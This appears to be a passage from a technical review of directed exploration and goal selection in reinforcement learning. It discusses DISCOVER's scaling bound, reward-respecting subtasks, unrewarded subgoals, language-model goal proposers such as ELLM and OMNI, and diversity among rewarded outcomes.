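Directing exploration toward the task matters more when goals have more dimensions. To explore a ball of radius R in m dimensions at a resolution of ε, an agent must cover roughly (R/ε)ᵐ cells. A direct route from the centre to the edge passes through only about R/ε of them. The table uses R/ε = 10 and ignores constant factors.

| Dimensions | Cells in the whole space | Corridor one cell wide | Corridor three cells wide |
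|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 | 90 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10 | 270 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 2,430 |

The last column shows that an agent with an imperfect sense of direction still explores more cells as dimensions are added. In six dimensions, though, it has to explore only about 1/400 as many cells as an agent that covers every cell.

*DISCOVER* includes a proof that, under certain assumptions, the number of episodes before the target comes within reach grows no faster than

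Dd²/κ³,

ignoring logarithmic factors. D is the number of steps on the shortest route, d is the number of features that describe a goal, and κ measures how far the agent's abilities extend beyond the goals it has already selected. Doubling the distance doubles the bound, while halving κ multiplies it by eight. The size of the goal space doesn't appear in the formula, whereas AdaGoal's bound grows with the number of states.

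The proof makes four main assumptions:

- The true values are linear functions of d features that the agent knows in advance.
- After each attempt, the agent receives a noisy measurement of the chosen goal's true value, including its distance from the target.
- The goal space contains the shortest route from every goal to the target.
- The agent has at least a fixed chance of reaching any goal close enough to one it has selected before.

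Under the first assumption, the bound can still depend on the size of the space. If the agent stores values in a table, each cell needs its own feature, so a million cells give d² = 10¹². The bound is small only if a few features describe the whole space well. The second assumption is harder to accept, because an agent that has never reached the target can't measure the distance to it. The researchers treat this second assumption as a condition on generalisation and acknowledge that an agent that can't generalise in this way may never reach the target.

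### Mazes in two to six dimensions

The experiments support the covering argument. The researchers generated random mazes in two to six dimensions and counted the steps until an agent reached the target in 10% of its attempts, up to a limit of 50 million steps. Undirected selection eventually worked in two dimensions but consistently failed in four or more, while DISCOVER solved mazes in up to six.

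One of the undirected rules used the same achievability and novelty terms but left out relevance, so the comparison shows what relevance added. That rule failed, and MEGA, which picks the rarest achievable goal, failed in the same way. Both failed because the number of places to explore grew too fast, not because they explore badly.

A rough estimate of which direction to explore was often enough. In one test, the agent judged relevance by straight-line distance, and the researchers added random errors to the target's position. It still solved mazes that agents using the undirected rules could not. In a harder maze for a simulated four-legged robot, straight-line distance worked slightly better than learning relevance from scratch, although it ignores walls. Using values learned by a simple point agent in a maze with the same layout also helped, and the robot then explored only in the right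 direction.

In the robot-arm task, the arm had to move a cube to a set position, in some versions around obstacles. DISCOVER did best, but an agent that used hindsight relabelling and always aimed at the final position, with no intermediate goals, beat some of the undirected rules, including choosing subgoals by novelty. The researchers attribute this to the open space around the arm, where an agent can place the cube in many positions that teach it little about the target. Like the far corner, these positions are all reachable and controllable.

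All these goals were positions, so a television could not have become a goal. The target, g*, was also a known point in the same space. An agent that knows only that some event will bring a reward has no g* to put into the formula.

### Relevance from the task's reward

If the agent has received some reward, it can use that to shape its subgoals. In the usual approach, an option for reaching a doorway takes the shortest path, regardless of how much reward the agent loses along the way. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose that the option should also collect as much of the task's reward as possible on the way. When the option stops, the agent receives the estimated value of the state it has reached plus a bonus for a chosen feature, such as being in the doorway.

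The estimated value is a weighted sum of the state's features. If xᵢ(s) is the chosen feature, wᵢ its current weight and w̄ᵢ one of the highest values that weight takes, then

stopping bonus = (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s).

An option learned from a feature's subtask prepares the agent for times when that feature is especially valuable. Sutton and colleagues advise against making a subtask from a feature whose weight never changes, because the agent can learn the feature's value once and then has nothing more to plan.

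In a test of this idea, an agent moved through a grid of two rooms and lost 1 point for each step in a region between the start and the doorway. The shortest-path option went straight through this region, while the reward-respecting option went round it. The agent needed far less computation to plan a good route with the reward-respecting option, whereas the shortest-path option made planning slower than with ordinary moves alone. The doorway was a sensible subgoal in both cases, so the route to a subgoal can matter as much as the choice of subgoal.

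The bonus has to be small enough for the task's reward to affect the option's path. Suppose a detour takes four extra steps and avoids three penalties. With a discount of 0.99, the extra steps reduce the value of a bonus of 1 by about 0.04, so the detour is worth taking. They reduce the value of a bonus of 100 by almost 4, which is more than the penalties, so the option takes the direct path through them. In the experiment, a bonus weight of 100 produced the shortest path.

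In a larger grid with four rooms and unreliable moves, planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options and then two other kinds. Planning with ordinary moves alone started slowly but ended with a slightly higher estimated value than planning with any of the options, though Sutton and colleagues say the difference may not be significant.

These experiments measured how quickly an agent plans once it has learned accurate models of its options. They don't show that reward-respecting subtasks help an agent find a sparse reward, and the formula suggests that they can't do so alone. Before the agent finds its first reward, every reward and weight in the formula is zero. A bonus based on past weights is also zero, so the option has no target. If the bonus is set to 1 by hand, as it was in these experiments, the option takes the shortest path to the chosen feature,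 whether that is the key or the corner.

### Subgoals that earn no reward

*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) studies tasks where necessary steps bring no reward. The test environment is a grid with four agents and three laser beams. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass, but it dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. The agents receive rewards for collecting gems and reaching the exit, but not for crossing a beam.

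MASER and HAVEN, two methods that look for subgoals, did no better after four million steps than VDN, a standard method for training cooperating agents without subgoals. VDN could not complete the task. MASER identifies subgoals partly by the reward the agents can expect, so it has little information for choosing them when the necessary steps earn no reward.

All the methods completed the task once the researchers added a reward for crossing the beams. They added it through potential-based shaping, a standard technique that leaves the best policy unchanged. This confirms that the missing rewards had made the task hard, but it doesn't show that the subgoal methods can identify rewarded subgoals, since VDN also succeeded.

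In a smaller grid with two beams, the researchers also delayed the new reward by zero to four steps after each crossing. The agents learned better policies when the delay was shorter, even though the number of rewards stayed the same. In the room with the key and door, the reward comes only after the agent has carried the key to the door, which may take dozens of steps.

Molinghen and Lenaerts tested two multi-agent methods on one map, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that no existing method finds such subgoals. They also tested an older method that builds a graph of visited states and looks for narrow connections between dense regions. It found the bottleneck easily for one agent and less clearly for two, but failed for three, and its computing time grew exponentially with the number of agents. So an agent can find some unrewarded subgoals from the shape of the environment,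 provided the environment is small enough to map.

### Language models as a source of goals

People who see a key and a locked door in a game usually guess what the key is for. A large language model has read enough about keys and doors to make the same guess. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, use such guesses to set an agent's goals. Their method, ELLM, works as follows:

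1. A program describes the agent's surroundings in words.
2. The language model reads this description and a list of possible verbs, and suggests what to do next.
3. After each action, another description states what the agent has just done.
4. If this description is close enough in meaning to a suggestion, the agent receives a reward, but only once per episode for each suggestion.

One experiment tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, where the player gathers materials and makes tools. The experiment added many pointless actions, such as trying to drink a tree. Without any reward from the game, the ELLM agent unlocked about six achievements per episode, while agents driven by novelty, including RND and APT, unlocked fewer than three.

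Two of the comparison agents show how much a good list of goals helps. Both received rewards for goals they had not yet achieved in that episode. One received them for any goal expressible in the game, including nonsensical ones, and unlocked fewer than three achievements. The other had a perfect list of sensible goals and unlocked nine. The language model's list therefore provided about half of this possible gain.

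The language model filtered out much of the irrelevant novelty. About 65% of its suggestions were sensible and possible, 14% did not fit the agent's situation, 16% went against common sense, and 5% were impossible in the game. The impossible suggestions never earned a reward, but those that went against common sense accounted for 32% of the rewards, twice their share of the suggestions.

The agent's practice also helped it with later tasks. ELLM was the only method to have some success on all seven tasks tested in Crafter, although results varied widely between runs. The language model ELLM used is now very old, and Du and colleagues found that larger models made much better suggestions.

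### Ranking goals by interest

A language model can also choose among existing goals. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) first weights each task by learning progress. A language model then labels each task as interesting or boring, given what the agent can already do, and OMNI multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.

The method was tested in Crafter on 15 interesting tasks mixed with 90 boring ones, such as collecting two pieces of wood, or three, and so on up to ten. The tests also included 1,023 tasks that always ended in failure. An agent that chose evenly among all the tasks would spend about 1.3% of its attempts on the interesting ones. The table shows the median number of tasks learned over ten runs of 100 million steps each, counting a task as learned if the agent's success rate was at least 20%.

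| Selection rule | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | All tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| Even choice | 3 | 4 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| Learning progress and interest | 14 | 82 |

Selecting tasks by learning progress removed the impossible ones but not the boring ones. If the remaining 105 tasks all showed equal progress, the agent would spend 86% of its attempts on boring tasks. Using the language model's judgement would cut that share to about 0.6%. The agent trained with that judgement also learned more of the boring tasks, probably because an agent that can make a wide range of tools has already learned most of what it needs for a boring task like collecting ten pieces of wood.

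The language model did almost as well as a perfect judge built for comparison. But the researchers made the boring tasks by repeating, combining or renaming the interesting ones, and a language model can easily detect such patterns. Interest is also a broader criterion than relevance. OMNI is designed to train an agent with many skills, so it may choose many tasks that don't help with a particular goal.

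Later methods extend these ideas. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) uses a language model to invent tasks, and compares each one with the most similar tasks in an archive to check whether it is interestingly new. *MAGELLAN* (2025) predicts learning progress for goals described in language, and its agent mastered every goal in a large set. The method learns which goals are related, so practice on one also informs the estimates for others. This could reduce the sampling error that makes a hundred random pictures look like progress.

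*Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to relevance in the sense used here. Its language model chooses the next goal based on a description of the task and the history of states and goals. The method often limits the choice to a list of valid goals for that task, which someone may still have to prepare.

Language models can also choose goals with too little variety. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, gave five language models and 175 people a game with six potions to brew. On each of 144 turns, players chose which potion to attempt, and they learned the recipes by trial and error. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose easy potions more often than people did, and most of the models tended to repeat the same potion. GPT-5 and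 Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did much worse in a later test of all six recipes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception because it learned nearly every recipe, though it still spread its choices less evenly than people did. These models are no longer current, and they were not instructed to seek variety, whereas the OMNI prompt includes that instruction. Still, the results suggest that if a language model chooses goals freely in place of a novelty rule, the agent could end up repeating easy goals instead of pursuing useless new ones. ELLM prevents this by removing goals that the agent has already achieved in the episode, and Du and colleagues found this step essential.

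### When the necessary step looks irrelevant

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who introduced novelty search, make the strongest case for diversity. In deceptive tasks, getting closer to the goal by the obvious measure leads to a dead end. The steps that do lead to the goal, which Lehman and Stanley call stepping stones, may not resemble it. A search that rewards only apparent progress discards these steps, while novelty search keeps them because they are new.

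The key can be such a stepping stone. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of a room, with the door ten steps to the east and the key ten steps to the west. The shortest solution takes 30 steps, and the first ten lead away from the door. Before the first success, a relevance estimate based on position will rate the cell beside the door as almost perfect. The table applies the simplified DISCOVER score to both subgoals, with α = 0.15 and no novelty term.

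| Subgoal | Steps from the start | Apparent steps left | Score | True steps left | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell beside the door, without the key | 9 | 1 | −2.2 | 39 | −34.5 |
| The key | 10 | 20 | −18.5 | 20 | −18.5 |

The agent would choose the key by a wide margin if its values were correct, but with the apparent values it would choose the cell beside the door unless the networks' disagreement about the key exceeded their disagreement about the cell by more than 16 steps. Adjusting α raises this threshold to 19 steps, because the agent reaches the cell almost every time and α therefore falls towards zero.

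Failing to open the door may not correct the mistake either. The agent selects only goals it has already reached, so until it first opens the door, it never sets out to open it and never records a failure. It could still find the key by accident while acting at random at the end of an episode, but it would start from the wrong side of the room.

A diversity objective handles this room well. If the room has 100 cells and the agent can recognise whether it has the key, there are about 200 combinations of cell and key status to visit. An agent that always tries the least visited combination within reach needs at most about 100 attempts to step on the key. Every cell then counts as new again because the agent is holding the key, and within roughly another 100 attempts it opens the door without having to guess what the key is for. In a room with a television, the number of combinations would be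 far larger and this advantage could disappear.

Experiments with ELLM provide some direct evidence that relevance filters discard necessary steps. In Crafter, the player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, but ELLM's language model never suggested making one. Du and colleagues warn that an omission like this can permanently prevent an agent from learning an important skill. In a second test, where a robot tidied a house, the language model rejected between 12% and 50% of the correct places for objects, depending on the task. The agent did much better in the two tasks where these errors were less common.

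A relevance filter's mistakes do more harm when it removes a subgoal than when it only makes the subgoal less likely. Suppose the filter wrongly excludes the key, but the agent ignores the filter in 10% of its attempts and chooses evenly among the room's 100 cells. It will still pick the key about once in 1,000 attempts, which takes ten times as long as choosing evenly every time. OMNI also leaves boring tasks a small chance, but it multiplies their weight by 0.001, which could make the wait up to a thousand times as long. Du and colleagues suggest adding a novelty bonus such as RND to the language model's rewards. This would let the agent discover a missing pickaxe but would also make it vulnerable to noise again.

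Lehman and Stanley have since helped to develop a filter themselves in *OMNI*, which argues that agents exploit simple measures of novelty by producing many trivial variations. But its filter uses a language model to judge whether a task is worth learning, not whether it resembles a fixed target, so it could keep a stepping stone that a distance estimate would reject. The model would probably rate a key as interesting wherever it lay, but it would have more trouble judging an object whose use nobody has written about.

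DISCOVER was tested only in mildly deceptive environments, so its successes are inconclusive. The mazes had walls and detours, but the agent never had to fetch an object to open the exit. The robot arm task came closest to requiring such a step, since the arm had to reach the cube before moving it.

### Diversity among rewarded outcomes

One compromise is to seek diversity only among outcomes that the task rewards. Singh, Saket and Raghuveer (2025), in *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks with many acceptable outcomes, such as a robot that can succeed by reaching any of several places. If d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, with later steps discounted, their objective is

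Z = Σ [d(s) − d(s)²/2],

where the sum covers only rewarded states. With three such states, an agent that spends all its time in one of them scores 0.5, while one that divides its time evenly scores about 0.83. Time in an empty corner or in front of a television adds nothing.

The method builds a collection of policies. In each round, it estimates d(s), how often the current collection visits each rewarded state s. It then trains a new policy with a reward of 1 − d(s) in those states and zero everywhere else, so the reward is higher in the less visited ones. It adds this policy to the collection. For each episode, the agent draws one policy from the collection at random.

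In a small example with seven states, three of them rewarded, the new method divided its visits among the rewarded states without losing reward, while a method that spreads visits over all states also spent time in the unrewarded ones. On four simulated robot tasks, the new method matched the best competitor's reward and visited a wide range of rewarded states.

The compromise removes the incentive to seek irrelevant variety, but it starts to work only after the agent has found some reward. It also gives no credit for getting the key, which earns no reward by itself. If opening the door is the only rewarded outcome, Z increases with the time spent there, and the diversity term has no other rewarded outcomes to spread visits across. Singh and colleagues use RND to find the rewarded states, so a television can distract the agent before it has seen any reward.
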